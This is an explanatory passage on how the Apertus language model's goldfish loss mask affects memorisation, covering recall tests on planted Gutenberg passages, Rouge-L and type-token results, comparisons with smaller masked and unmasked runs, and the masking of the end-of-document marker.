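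To test recall, the developers had planted passages from Project Gutenberg in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They gave the finished models the opening of each passage and used Rouge-L to compare the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The table shows results for the 70B model, including the type-token ratio (the number of different tokens divided by the total), which is low when a text repeats itself. The ratio is about 0.54 in the original passages.

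| Times in training | Rouge-L, greedy decoding | Rouge-L, random sampling | Type-token ratio, greedy | Type-token ratio, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0.235 | 0.499 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.504 |

Passages that the model had read 128 times scored almost the same as passages it had never read. With greedy decoding, the model often fell into loops, which explains the low ratios in the fourth column. Looping text scores badly on recall regardless of what the model remembers, so the developers also tested random sampling. This produced text nearly as varied as the originals, but recall was still no higher.

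This test could not detect suppression below the starting level, although the developers describe the goldfish loss as suppressing recall. Unrelated passages also score 0.18 because they share common words, so a penalty could hardly have lowered the score.

Nobody trained an unmasked Apertus for comparison. The closest substitute is the set of much smaller runs by Xu and colleagues, in which an unmasked 8B model learned most of the repeated passages and a masked one did not. Masking did little harm to those models' performance. The masked 8B model had a better perplexity on Wikipedia than the unmasked one (12.44 against 13.15), although the masked 1B model was slightly worse than its unmasked counterpart.

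The mask is probably not the only reason for Apertus's low scores. The masked 8B model in the smaller runs used the same mask settings but recalled somewhat more than Apertus did. Gutenberg text made up about 2% of that model's training data but only around one token in 6,000 of Apertus's, so Apertus had far more chance to forget a passage while training on other text. Even without the mask, Apertus might have recalled less than the unmasked model in the smaller runs. But forgetting does not fully explain the scores, because among the best-remembered passages, Apertus recalled those from the first 9 trillion tokens better than those added later. The developers warn, though, that the two groups may differ in difficulty.

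Besides the 22 passages from famous works that got past the mask, Apertus scored high on tables, recipe lists and contents pages. The developers count these as false positives because the model had learned the format, not the particular text. Recall was higher for more repetitive passages, with a correlation of about −0.5 between Rouge-L and the type-token ratio. A masked token in a repetitive list is easy to guess from the surrounding tokens, so the mask does little to keep it out of the model's output.

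The end-of-document marker in Apertus is closer to an always-masked slur, since the developers dropped the loss on it. If this mask covers the marker as a target, the pretrained models should give it a very low probability, as Jamba does with its opening marker. The weights are public, so anyone could check this.

The Apertus developers scored web documents in nine languages with a toxicity classifier and deleted the highest-scoring 5% before training. They applied the goldfish mask to the remaining text without regard to meaning, so Apertus can't show how reading insults with their loss masked affects the probability a model assigns to them.
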